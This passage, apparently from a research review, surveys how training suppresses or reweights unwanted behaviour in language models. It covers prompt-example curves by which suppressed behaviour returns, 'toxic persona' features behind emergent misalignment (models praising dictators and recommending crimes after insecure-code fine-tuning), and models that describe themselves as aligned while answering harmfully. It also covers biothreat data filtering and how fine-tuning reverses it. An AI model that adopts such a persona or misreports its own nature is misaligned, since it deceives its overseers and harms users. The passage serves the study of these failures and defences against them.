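Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used text closer to ordinary language. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight unrelated directions, changing direction about every 20 tokens. A network with 110 million weights then trained on the documents without labels for the directions. A linear formula applied to this network's activations identified the current direction 57.7 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing and 76.2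 percent for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the writing process. Each token carried only 0.05 to 0.1 units of evidence on the logarithmic scale of β. Over twenty tokens, that gives a likelihood ratio of about 3 to 7, so the ratio of 10 per sentence in the worked example is reasonable.

There is less evidence for large models trained on real text. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Google's 9-billion-weight Gemma 2 model for groups of internal features that might jointly encode such probabilities. In five of the 13 candidate groups, the features together predicted the next token better than the best single feature did. An experiment that altered the activations supported only one of those five, which seemed to concern whether a text is in the first, second or third person. Levinson calls the findings preliminary, and they don't show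 that the model keeps a running estimate of whether the text's source is harmful.

If a model did keep such an estimate, it might be separate from its other estimates. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained networks on five independent hidden processes whose outputs were combined into single tokens. A joint record of all five would vary in 242 dimensions, but separate records need only 10. The networks used about 10, and represented each process in its own set of directions at right angles to the rest. Early in training, they tended to use separate records even when the processes were not fully independent and this made predictions worse. An engineer might therefore be able to change a model's estimate of how hostile a source is without changing its estimate of the topic. That would lower the weight of H selectively, but a prompt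 that raised the weight again could still produce the text that H makes probable.

### Predicting when a suppressed behaviour returns

Lowering a component's weight and damaging the component have different effects when a prompt contains more and more examples of the unwanted behaviour. Suppose an example has a probability of 0.5 under the unwanted component H and 0.05 under G, and H's weight α is 0.001. The model gives the first example a probability of about 0.05. After three examples, the probability of another is about 0.28, and after five it is almost 0.5. If α is cut to 0.000001, the prompt needs three more examples to reach the same probabilities, but they still rise towards 0.5. If training had instead damaged H, so that the example's probability under H was only 0.1, the model's probability would level off at 0.1.

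Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a general curve of this kind and used it to test whether fine-tuning lowers a component's prior weight or damages the model's knowledge of it. They trained small models on text from five artificial sources in equal shares, then fine-tuned them on one source alone. Small amounts of fine-tuning sharply lowered the prior weight of the other four sources but did little to the models' knowledge of them. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before examples in the prompt stopped bringing the other sources back. Direct preference optimization did more damage to the components, but it also lowered the probabilities of text from the source it was supposed to favour.

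Arora and colleagues then compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. On harmful requests and three tests of undesirable personality traits, tuning had lowered the prior weight of the unsafe behaviour, but with enough examples the weight still rose to near its maximum. They suggest that the tuning may have been too small compared with pretraining to change more than the prior.

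The Bayesian curve fits language models about as well as curves with no Bayesian basis, so its success does not prove that the models follow Bayes' rule. When Arora and colleagues fitted it to seven tuned models with 1 to 405 billion weights, its average error was 0.163, while three non-Bayesian curves had errors between 0.160 and 0.168. In the artificial setting, the Bayesian curve was better at predicting the rest of a curve from the first 5 percent, with an error of 0.049 against 0.062 for the next best. Its main appeal is that its parameters can be interpreted, but the conclusion that tuning changes only the prior depends on that interpretation being correct.

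A newer test by Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, combined examples in the prompt with a vector added to the activations. They used yes-or-no questions about traits such as narcissism and modelled the logarithm of the odds of the trait as

b + am + cN^(1−d),

where b reflects the prior odds, m is the strength of the push, N is the number of examples, and a, c and d are constants fitted to the data. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, predictions for strengths left out of the fitting had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour. The formula also predicted how many examples it takes for the trait to become more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97. In this model, pushing the activations away from a trait amounts to lowering α. It subtracts a constant from the log odds, and enough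 examples make up for it.

The exponent changes the earlier arithmetic in the developer's favour, because each new example adds less evidence than the last. If d were 0.5 and the first example had a ratio of 10, an α of 0.001 would need nine examples to reach even odds, and an α of 0.000001 would need 36. The thousandfold reduction would then add 27 examples instead of three. Wolf and colleagues show in an appendix that the total evidence still grows without limit when β shrinks in this way, so a prompt that overcomes the lower weight still exists, though it is longer.

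The formula fits averages over many prompts better than individual cases, and it breaks down when the push is very strong. In one small model, Phi-4-mini, pushing had no clear effect. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) may explain some of this. It reports that models' estimates of the mean and spread of a set of numbers lie on curved surfaces in the space of activations. Pushing activations in a straight line can move them off such a surface and change other properties as well, which happens less when the push follows the curve.

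## Personas as components

Narcissism, one of the traits in the experiments by Bigelow and colleagues, describes a writer, and a narcissist can write about tax, football or chemistry. If a network sorts its training text by the kind of person who might have written it, the components that matter most for its behaviour are characters. A developer who sorts documents by subject would then split the mixture into the wrong components.

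### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes personas as the characters a base model learns to simulate in order to predict text. To continue a story about two rivals for a job, for example, the model has to track what each rival wants and knows. Its personas include real people, fictional villains and robots from films. A chatbot is a model that is given a transcript of a conversation between a user and an "Assistant" and writes the Assistant's next lines, as it would for any other character.

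Each persona is a component of the mixture with its own weight, and H contains the personas that the developer doesn't want. Marks and colleagues treat each fine-tuning example as evidence about who the Assistant is. If an example pairs a request x with an answer y, personas that would probably answer x with y gain weight and the others lose it. Unlike a prompt, fine-tuning changes the persona weights for all conversations.

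Some of the evidence comes from odd side effects of fine-tuning. One model, fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds, began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, and gave the number of US states as 38. Bird names are unrelated to the number of states, but a person who used those names would probably have lived at that time. Researchers also found a pattern of activations in Claude Opus 4.5 that appears both when the model withholds information and when it processes stories about characters who hide their thoughts. Chat models also describe themselves as human without any obvious reason in their later training. When asked why humans crave sugar, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors".

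In *The persona selection model*, Anthropic's team says it is less confident about how complete the account is, since later training might also give a model goals that belong to no persona. It is also less confident that the account will stay accurate as developers do more training after pretraining. The LessWrong essay *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* calls persona theory an incomplete model of AI behaviour, both now and in future.

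An experiment by Marks and colleagues bears on whether later training changes only which persona plays the Assistant. They wrote a user's message in which a coin flip decides between a harmless task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to choose and a harmful one that it tends to avoid. The message stopped just before the result, and the model continued it. In the model's continuations, the coin landed on the harmless task 88 percent of the time and on the harmful one 1 percent of the time. Over many variants of the test, the version without later training stayed near even odds. The later training had therefore also changed the text the model writes outside the Assistant's lines. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may leak into the rest of the transcript.

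### Emergent misalignment

The best-known evidence for personas is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples produces harmful behaviour on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. According to Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, it gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent of the time on a set of 48. Most of the effect disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course.

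A small calculation shows how the persona account explains this. Suppose the Assistant could be a careful, careless or malicious programmer, with starting weights of 98, 1.9 and 0.1 percent. When asked for ordinary code, these personas insert a security hole 1, 10 and 50 percent of the time, respectively.

| Insecure examples | Careful | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
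| 1 | 80% | 16% | 4% |
| 2 | 18% | 35% | 46% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 13% | 86% |

After three examples, the malicious persona dominates, so the model also expresses that persona's opinions on dictators. If the user asks for insecure code to teach a class, all three programmers would write it, so the example leaves their weights unchanged.

The calculation's result depends on the probabilities, which nobody has measured. If careless programmers left holes as reliably as malicious ones, the careless persona would keep its 19-to-1 lead and the model would merely become sloppy. Numbers that fit the observed result are easy to choose afterward. The calculation also predicts too large an effect, because 6,000 examples would push the malicious persona's weight to practically 100 percent, while the observed rates were 6 and 20 percent. Either networks learn far less from each example than Bayes' rule implies,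 or the new weights apply mainly to some kinds of prompt.

Even so, a single component gaining weight would naturally explain such a broad change. It also suggests a problem with subtracting content topic by topic. A filter for hatred or violent crime would have passed all 6,000 examples, because they contain only code. The text that taught the model to praise dictators was already in its pretraining data, and the code changed how often the model drew on it.

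### Finding the persona inside the network

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for this component directly in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They first reproduced the effect by training GPT-4o on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused misalignment in a reasoning model. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written answer, so they suggest that the training drew on something the model already contained.

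They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set. They trained it on activations from part of GPT-4o's pretraining data, so its features reflect distinctions that matter in ordinary text. Of its 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after harmful fine-tuning. They added each one to the original model's activations and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

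The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, is active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. In Wang and colleagues' main comparison, the rise in its activity separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found comparable features in four models with public weights and linked those features to web text about villains.

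Wang and colleagues also varied the share of bad examples while keeping the total at 6,000. Misaligned answers appeared when 25 percent of the data was bad for health advice, and 75 percent for code. The toxic persona feature was already more active at 5 percent, when the tests found no misaligned answers. This fits a component whose weight rises before misaligned answers appear in a modest number of samples.

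The effect was easy to reverse. Retraining on about 120 examples of secure code reduced misalignment to 0.1 percent, and retraining on a similar number of correct answers about health reduced it to 0.5 percent. But the model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the model retrained on secure code. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes later experiments in which further training on harmless data, or mixing harmless data into the original set, hid the misalignment from general tests, but it persisted on prompts that resembled the original training data. These repairs therefore fail the test of completeness, as one would expect if they only lower the persona's weight.

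### Removing the persona during training

A feature found by studying misaligned models could be a by-product of the harmful training. Nadaf avoided this problem by extracting the persona first. A 14-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 processed the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical, the difference in activations reflected only who was supposed to be speaking. Nadaf repeated this in four unrelated domains and kept the four main directions of difference in each, out of 5,120 dimensions. The overlap between domains was 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.0008 for random directions.

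Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful data while deleting these directions from its activations at every step. None of the model's 2,100 answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 27.7 percent without the deletion. Deleting the same number of random directions left the misalignment rate at 27.5 percent. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised the rate from zero to 45.4 percent, and at least 98 percent of the answers remained coherent.

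The same deletion did almost nothing when Nadaf applied it to the gradient, the list of adjustments that training makes to the weights. The rate was 26.6 percent with the deletion and 26.7 percent without. The model could still learn to produce the persona's activations by changing the weights in other directions. The comparison is imperfect because the experiments on activations trained seven kinds of weight matrix and those on gradients trained two. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a component visible in the activations occupies a matching part of the weights.

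Intervening after fine-tuning was less effective. Deleting the directions from the activations of an already misaligned model removed about a third of the misalignment. Three attempts to edit the persona out of the weights failed. After one of them, about 97 percent of the persona's representation had formed again in the space the edit was meant to clear.

The successful intervention also failed the selectivity test. The model no longer learned the narrow behaviour in its training data, and its score on that task fell from 0.902 to zero. This may be weaker evidence against selectivity than it seems, because the behaviour was bad advice and the score came from the same alignment ratings as the main result. Nadaf did not test whether the model could still write a convincing villain in a story, so the deletion may have removed its ability to portray bad characters at all.

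Nadaf compares two explanations for the breadth of the effect. On the inference account, a network treats the bad examples as evidence about their author, as in the calculation with the three programmers. On the accumulation account, training changes whatever weights help with the narrow task, and some of them happen to affect other behaviour. Results from the first training step support both accounts. When the code was identical, the step moved the model further towards misaligned answers if the code was presented as ordinary work than if it was presented as course material, as the inference account predicts. But the difference was only about 7 percent of the movement common to both presentations. A step on harmless chat moved the model slightly further towards misaligned answers than a step on insecure code.

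The full training runs on code gave less support to the inference account. The models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, and those trained on the educational version 4.5 to 8.0 percent, so the runs did not reproduce the previously reported contrast. Nadaf used only one model, which had already been trained as an assistant. That training may have created or sharpened the persona directions, so they are not necessarily a component of the pretraining mixture.

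### One villain or several

Models fine-tuned on different kinds of harmful data behave differently, which suggests that such training does not always raise the weight of the same villain persona. In the OpenAI experiments, models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. No single feature reproduced the full pattern of any fine-tuned model. Adding the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while adding a sarcasm feature did lead to more factual errors. A mixture can account for these differences by giving weight to several unwanted personas at once, but a developer then has several components to subtract.

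In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested whether the models' descriptions of themselves matched their behavior. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on six harmful datasets and asked it which of two AI systems, one aligned and one misaligned, it more closely resembled. They also asked each version 350 questions, ten times each, and counted how often at least one of the ten answers was harmful.

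| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Worst of ten answers harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Financial, sports and medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Legal advice | 0% | 92% |

When they showed each model one of its own answers beside an alternative and asked which it was more likely to produce, the models split the same way. The model trained on financial advice picked its own harmful answers 99 percent of the time. The model trained on insecure code picked its harmless answers 97 percent of the time and its harmful ones 14 percent of the time.

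A persona could still explain the second group, because a villain who lies would also choose the flattering description, just as people who hide security holes in code do not usually announce it. But in a preliminary analysis of the activations, the directions for harmful behaviour and for self-description were almost at right angles in every model. Weckauff and colleagues take this as a sign that training can change one without the other. If so, the traits are only loosely linked, and removing the persona as a unit might remove the harmful behaviour or might only stop the model from describing itself as harmful.

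In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) offer the most direct challenge to the idea of a shared villain persona. For 12 combinations of model and harmful dataset, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the training prompts in the original model's activations. The nearer the prompt, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. They averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which usually makes a correlation look stronger than it is for single prompts. Still, giving one persona a higher weight on every prompt would not produce this pattern.

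They also extracted from each misaligned model the direction in its activations that best captured its misalignment. The directions for medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine of 0.77 (1 means identical), while those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, at −0.04. Deleting the medical direction from a model trained on medical advice reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, but deleting the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3 percent. A developer who found a misalignment component in one model and removed it from another could therefore make the second model considerably more misaligned.

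Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from a switch to an evil persona, partly because models simply instructed to be evil showed no relation between distance and harm on average. But the correlation was +0.69 for one model and −0.66 for another, which showed nearly the same correlation (−0.65) after harmful fine-tuning. Their results are evidence against a single, generally evil persona, but they are compatible with narrower personas, such as a reckless adviser that appears mainly when someone asks for advice.

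### Persona-model collapse

All these versions of the persona account assume that fine-tuning leaves the characters intact and changes only their weights in the mixture. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that it also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct. They asked models to play 100 characters, including a Himalayan tour guide, and to answer 30 questions about morality on a scale from 0 to 5, ten times each. They compared four original models with versions fine-tuned on insecure code and versions fine-tuned on secure code.

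Insecure code made the characters cruder and less consistent. In GPT-4o, the share of answers at either end of the scale rose from 19 to 73 percent. Across the four models, a measure of agreement between repeated answers fell by an average of 75 percent. A loss of general ability does not seem to explain this. No model's accuracy fell detectably on an exam covering 57 subjects, and GPT-4o made no mistakes in 300 trials of a simple lookup task with the same answer format.

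However, secure code did much of the same damage. It raised GPT-4o's share of extreme answers to 48 percent and reduced the consistency measure by 60 percent on average. A mixture could also produce inconsistent answers even if its components were undamaged. If a dark persona has substantial weight while the model plays the tour guide, some answers will come from the guide and others from the dark persona. This could happen even though the team sampled with very little randomness, but only if the two answers were almost equally probable.

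Their second test measured a large Qwen model's activations on descriptions of 1,000 different characters. They calculated the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where λᵢ is the variance of the activations along the i-th independent direction. The ratio is 10 if the characters differ equally along ten directions and 1 if they differ along only one. Moving every character the same distance towards villainy would leave the ratio unchanged. At the final layer, training on insecure code reduced the ratio by 10.5 percent, about 7 percentage points more than training on secure code did. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference was only about half a percentage point, and there was one training run of each kind, so this result is suggestive at best.

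Another rival explanation is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what earlier training taught. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) raises the possibility that it contributes. Forgotten safety training cannot fully explain emergent misalignment, because Wang and colleagues found similarly high misalignment after fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never been safety-trained.

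### Telling reweighting from collapse

Reweighting and collapse can occur together, and they call for different remedies. After reweighting, the wanted personas are intact and only need their weight back. After a collapse, they have lost detail too, and removing H would not restore it. The two accounts make different predictions about a misaligned model:

| Observation | If only the Assistant's weights changed | If the persona machinery collapsed |
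|---|---|---|
| The model plays other characters | As distinct and consistent as before | Cruder and less consistent |
| Activations for different characters | Same spread, perhaps shifted | Spread along fewer directions |
| Brief retraining on good examples | The original behaviour returns in full | The Assistant improves but other characters stay blurred |
| Many good examples in the prompt | Good behaviour returns to its old level | Good behaviour levels off below it |

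Costa and Vicente's results on the first two rows favour some collapse, though the effect of secure code suggests that much of it comes from fine-tuning in general. By contrast, Nadaf added the persona directions to the original model and made almost half its answers misaligned without changing any weights, so broad misalignment does not require lasting damage to the model.

The quick recovery in the OpenAI experiments also looks more like reweighting, since 120 examples of secure code could hardly rebuild a damaged set of personas. But Wang and colleagues measured only how the Assistant behaved. Giving Costa and Vicente's questionnaire to the retrained model would show whether the tour guide had recovered as well. For the last row, researchers could use the method of Arora and colleagues, who added examples to the prompt to distinguish a lower prior weight from a damaged component.

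Costa and Vicente propose a more direct experiment: fine-tune a model on harmful data while also training it to keep its original questionnaire answers for each character, then test it on new characters and questions. If the Assistant still became harmful while the other characters stayed distinct, that would show reweighting can occur without collapse. If protecting the characters also protected the Assistant, that would suggest the damage helps cause the misalignment, although the extra training might just have kept the Assistant's weights from changing.

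## Filtering harmful knowledge out of the training data

Dangerous biology has its own vocabulary, so a developer can try to find and delete the documents that use it before training starts. A filter that sorts documents by topic would miss much of what a villain writes.

With a perfect filter, the network would train on G. A real filter misses some unwanted documents and deletes some wanted ones, so the network trains on an estimate of G.

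OpenAI said it filtered the pretraining data of an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (Fortune, 2025). But according to O'Brien and colleagues, the frontier developers that mentioned such filtering gave no precise details of what they removed or how well it worked. Most of the public evidence therefore comes from much smaller research models.

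### How a filter works

*Deep Ignorance* documents every step of one filter. O'Brien and colleagues started with 15,231 biology papers that experts had selected as a proxy for bioweapons knowledge. A language model listed the technical terms in each paper, and a second pass removed terms unrelated to biological risk. The team then compared these papers with ordinary biology papers and kept a term only if at least 40 percent of its occurrences were in the expert-selected papers. The final list had 6,178 terms.

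Looking up words takes little compute, so the list was the first test for all 410 million web documents in the corpus. The 91.58 percent with fewer than two listed terms went straight into the training set. The rest went to a classifier with about 400 million weights, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. Most of the expert-labelled examples were research papers, which are a poor sample of the web, so the team had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, and added labelled web pages.

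The classifier gives each passage of a document a score between 0 and 1, and the developer chooses a threshold. O'Brien and colleagues set it at 0.0105, so one mildly suspicious passage was enough to remove a whole document. At a threshold of 0.5, the same pipeline removed only 0.94 percent of the web documents. A developer who wants a stricter filter can skip the classifier and delete every document with two listed terms. That method removed 8.42 percent.

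In the last step, the team replaced what the filter had removed with documents that contained listed terms but had passed the classifier. Without replacements, the model would have trained on less science of every kind, and its biology score could have fallen for that reason alone. The whole procedure added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training.

### What filtering mistakes cost

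A false positive is a harmless document that the filter deletes, which reduces selectivity. A false negative is an unwanted document that the filter keeps, which reduces completeness. Precision and recall describe how often a filter makes these mistakes. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are unwanted, and recall is the share of unwanted documents that the filter flags.

In a test that included web pages, the word list had a recall of 98 percent and a precision of 44 percent. The low precision is unsurprising, since the list includes "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine". Precision must be lower still on the open web, where unwanted documents are much rarer than in the test. For example, suppose 1,000 of a million documents are unwanted. A strict filter catches 98 percent of them and flags 8 percent of the harmless documents. A lenient filter catches 70 percent of the unwanted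 documents and flags 0.5 percent of the harmless ones.

| | No filter | Lenient filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted documents kept | 1,000 | 300 | 20 |
| Harmless documents lost | 0 | about 5,000 | about 80,000 |
| Weight of H in the remaining text | 0.1% | 0.03% | 0.002% |

The strict filter deletes about 82 harmless documents for every unwanted one and divides α by 46. Filtering depends on keeping the network from learning H properly, rather than only making H rarer. If H were intact and merely had less weight, the Bayesian arithmetic for prompts implies that an attacker could make up for the reduction with only two more sentences, at a ratio of ten per sentence. That would be too little protection to justify deleting so many harmless documents. But a network has to learn H from examples, and 20 documents may be too few to teach it much.

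*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, by Chen, Tucker and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2025), compares six ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For one method, which closely follows the mixture formula, the researchers trained a "canary" model to specialize in harmful text and flagged any document that it predicted much better than an ordinary model did. This amounts to estimating the ratio H(s)/P(s) for each document s. The method performed worse in the tests than two others: giving a large model written instructions about what to flag, and training a small model on labelled examples.

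Those tests used documents written by a language model. The large model with instructions scored best, with 0.96 on a measure that combines precision and recall, against 0.94 for the small trained one. It was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so Chen and colleagues added it as a second check after the small model. A network trained on the data filtered this way showed slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect this happened because real web documents differ too much from the artificial ones. Developers can hardly judge a filter without training a model on the data it keeps.

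The small classifier alone worked better. On a multiple-choice test of harmful knowledge where guessing scores 25 percent, filtering lowered accuracy from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Chen and colleagues describe this 2.9-point drop as a one-third reduction, because the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance. Scores for prose, code and general knowledge did not fall significantly, nor did scores for ordinary chemistry and biology, the subjects most at risk from an overly strict filter. The removal was therefore selective but far from complete. Because the unfiltered model scored so close to chance, it is also hard to say how much harmful knowledge it had in the first place.

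### The *Deep Ignorance* models

O'Brien and colleagues trained long enough for the unfiltered model to answer half of the standard questions on biological threats, which gave them more to measure. Each of their models had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 500 billion tokens from the web, then on 50 billion in a final stage with more science and more questions and answers. The strictest filter removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the first stage and 9.36 percent in the final one. The general score below is the average of four tests, including the exam covering 57 subjects.

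| Filter | Threat questions, multiple choice | Threat questions, no options shown | 57-subject exam | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Word list in both stages | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Word list, with the classifier added in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Word list and classifier in both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

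Filtering did little or no harm to general ability. The model trained with the strictest filter scored about half a point lower on average than the unfiltered model, and the other two filtered models scored higher. These differences are probably quite noisy, since one filtered model gained seven points on one of the four tests, which involves predicting the last word of a passage.

How complete the removal appears depends on the form of the question. For the second column of scores, the prompt contains only the question, and the researchers check which of four answers the model assigns the highest probability. The filtered models scored at or near the 25 percent expected from guessing. When the prompt included the options, they scored 9 or 10 points above chance, at least half of the unfiltered model's lead.

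Some of this remainder may be test-taking skill. In the original test, always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent, and for 32 percent of the questions, three other language models all picked the right answer without seeing the question. O'Brien and colleagues left those questions out of the multiple-choice figures above, but weaker clues may remain. Knowledge of ordinary biology may also help a model rule out wrong options. If so, some of the unwanted ability comes from G, and no filter for H would remove it.

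The team also checked whether the filtered models scored lower only because they had seen fewer exam-style questions. They further trained the unfiltered model and a filtered one on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents from which the unwanted biology had been removed. Both gained about two points on the threat questions and the gap between them remained, which suggests that the filtered model lacked the knowledge itself.

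O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach the model false beliefs by replacing facts in the unwanted papers with errors and adding these papers to the final stage of training. This corrupted version of H brought no convincing improvement over filtering alone and often raised the threat scores. They suspect that even false text about biology familiarized the model with the subject and so helped it guess.

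### Retraining and reading

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of biothreat-related fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards applied after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles did not restore any of the knowledge.

The protection is modest in absolute terms, since the 300 million tokens are about a two-thousandth of the 550 billion used to train the model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that someone who already had suitable data could reverse the filter for less than 100 dollars. O'Brien and colleagues agree that an attacker able to run 100 steps of training could probably run several thousand. They expect obtaining the data to be harder than running the training, since the research datasets and tests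 they relied on cost more than 200,000 dollars to make, and genuinely dangerous material would take rarer expertise.

Removing H from the data can leave a model ignorant of the subject, but the model can still learn it with little further training because it already knows English, general science and how to answer questions. This doesn't mean that the removal was incomplete. Apart from the filter's mistakes, a filtered model is the baseline for measuring how durable a removal is.

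The same general abilities let the filtered models use the missing information when it was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the relevant summary first. A filtered model with a search tool could therefore regain much of what the filter removed, though O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same tool could look up the information directly.

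A filtered model's ability to use information supplied in its prompt can be useful when a company keeps the model on its own servers. The company could give vetted researchers access to a database of dual-use biology and withhold it from everyone else, without training two models. In an open-weight model the same ability is a weakness, because no combination of defences the team tried withstood fine-tuning together with a relevant passage in the prompt.

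### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A travel diary might contain 900 words about a market and 20 about how a doctor treated the writer's malaria. A document filter has to keep or delete the whole diary. If it keeps the diary, the 20 words will do little harm, but a large corpus has many such passages. If one in 100 documents contained 20 stray medical tokens, a corpus of 400 million documents would contain 80 million such tokens.

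Language models can learn from short passages within documents that are mostly about something else. OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 learned some basic French from English training documents, a few of which quoted a sentence or so of the language. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give this as a reason to filter individual tokens. They chose medicine as the subject to remove and biology as the most closely related subject to keep. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights on educational web pages.

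Labelling tokens takes more work than labelling documents, because a word like "virus" may refer to a disease or to a computer program. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that OpenAI used to find the toxic persona. They selected 600 features whose descriptions concerned medicine and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They also included neighbouring tokens with weaker activity, so that the label would cover the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". They then used these labels to train a small classifier that could process the whole corpus with little compute.

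They then compared two ways of excluding the flagged tokens. Loss masking leaves a medical word in the input, so the network can use it to predict later words, but does not train the network to predict the word itself. Removal replaces the word with a neutral placeholder. Loss masking preserves the sense of the sentence but may let the model learn something about the word from its surroundings. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

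Rathi and Radford measured the effect by working out how much compute it would take to train an unfiltered model that predicted medical text as badly as the filtered one. For the largest model, this was less than 1/7,000 of the compute they had used with token removal, and about 1/30 with document filtering. Both fractions shrank as models got larger, because the unfiltered models improved at medicine faster than the filtered ones.

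The figure of 7,000 is less certain than it sounds. Training compute in the paper grows roughly with the square of model size, so the smallest model took about 1/900 as much compute as the largest. The comparison therefore seems to extend the unfiltered models' curve well below the smallest model trained. Other tests support the direction of the result, if not its size. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. A judge rated the token-filtered model's answers to everyday health questions at least ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's, and one filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

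Token filtering slightly hurt performance in biology but not in other sciences or the humanities. To compare it with document filtering, Rathi and Radford varied the share of tokens they removed from 3 to 50 percent in models with 521 million weights. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering always did less damage to biology than document filtering did. The document classifier was more accurate at its task than the token classifier was at its own, so the advantage comes from removing smaller pieces of text.

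When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A mediocre classifier can still work if the developer sets the threshold low enough to remove far more text than necessary, because a large enough model can learn the wanted subjects from what is left. But the lower thresholds also made the models worse at everything.

A harder problem is that the classifier detects tokens about medicine, which may not be the tokens that teach a model medicine. A page on statistics could help a model interpret a drug trial without mentioning a drug. Rathi and Radford suggest using data attribution, instead of topic, to choose what to remove.

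### Training against the removed text

If a model can easily learn a subject that was filtered out of its training data, a developer might try to make it worse at learning that subject than a model that has simply never seen it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) attempted this in *DETER* by using the removed text. They filtered out the most strongly medical documents, up to 20 percent of the corpus, and trained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they inserted one step of gradient ascent on a subset of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. They did this from the start of pretraining, so the model developed its other abilities while the suppression was under way.

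The results below are for models with about a billion weights. Loss is higher when a model assigns lower probability to the correct answer, and the table gives the increase in loss over an unfiltered model. The last column gives the amount of medical text needed for the filtered model to predict such text as well as the unfiltered model does.

| Method | Increase in loss, medicine | Increase in loss, biology | Medical tokens needed to catch up |
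|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million |
| DETER | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million |

DETER increased the necessary text about 20-fold compared with document filtering alone, but only threefold in the smallest models, which have 113 million weights. It damaged biology somewhat more than document filtering did, but much less than token filtering. Some damage is to be expected, since Allouah and colleagues showed that moving away from H is harmless only until the data match G, and DETER pushes the model further than that. The table gives less support to token filtering than Rathi and Radford's results do. Under both kinds of filtering, the loss on medicine rose about three times as much as the loss on biology, so token filtering looks stronger here but hardly more selective.

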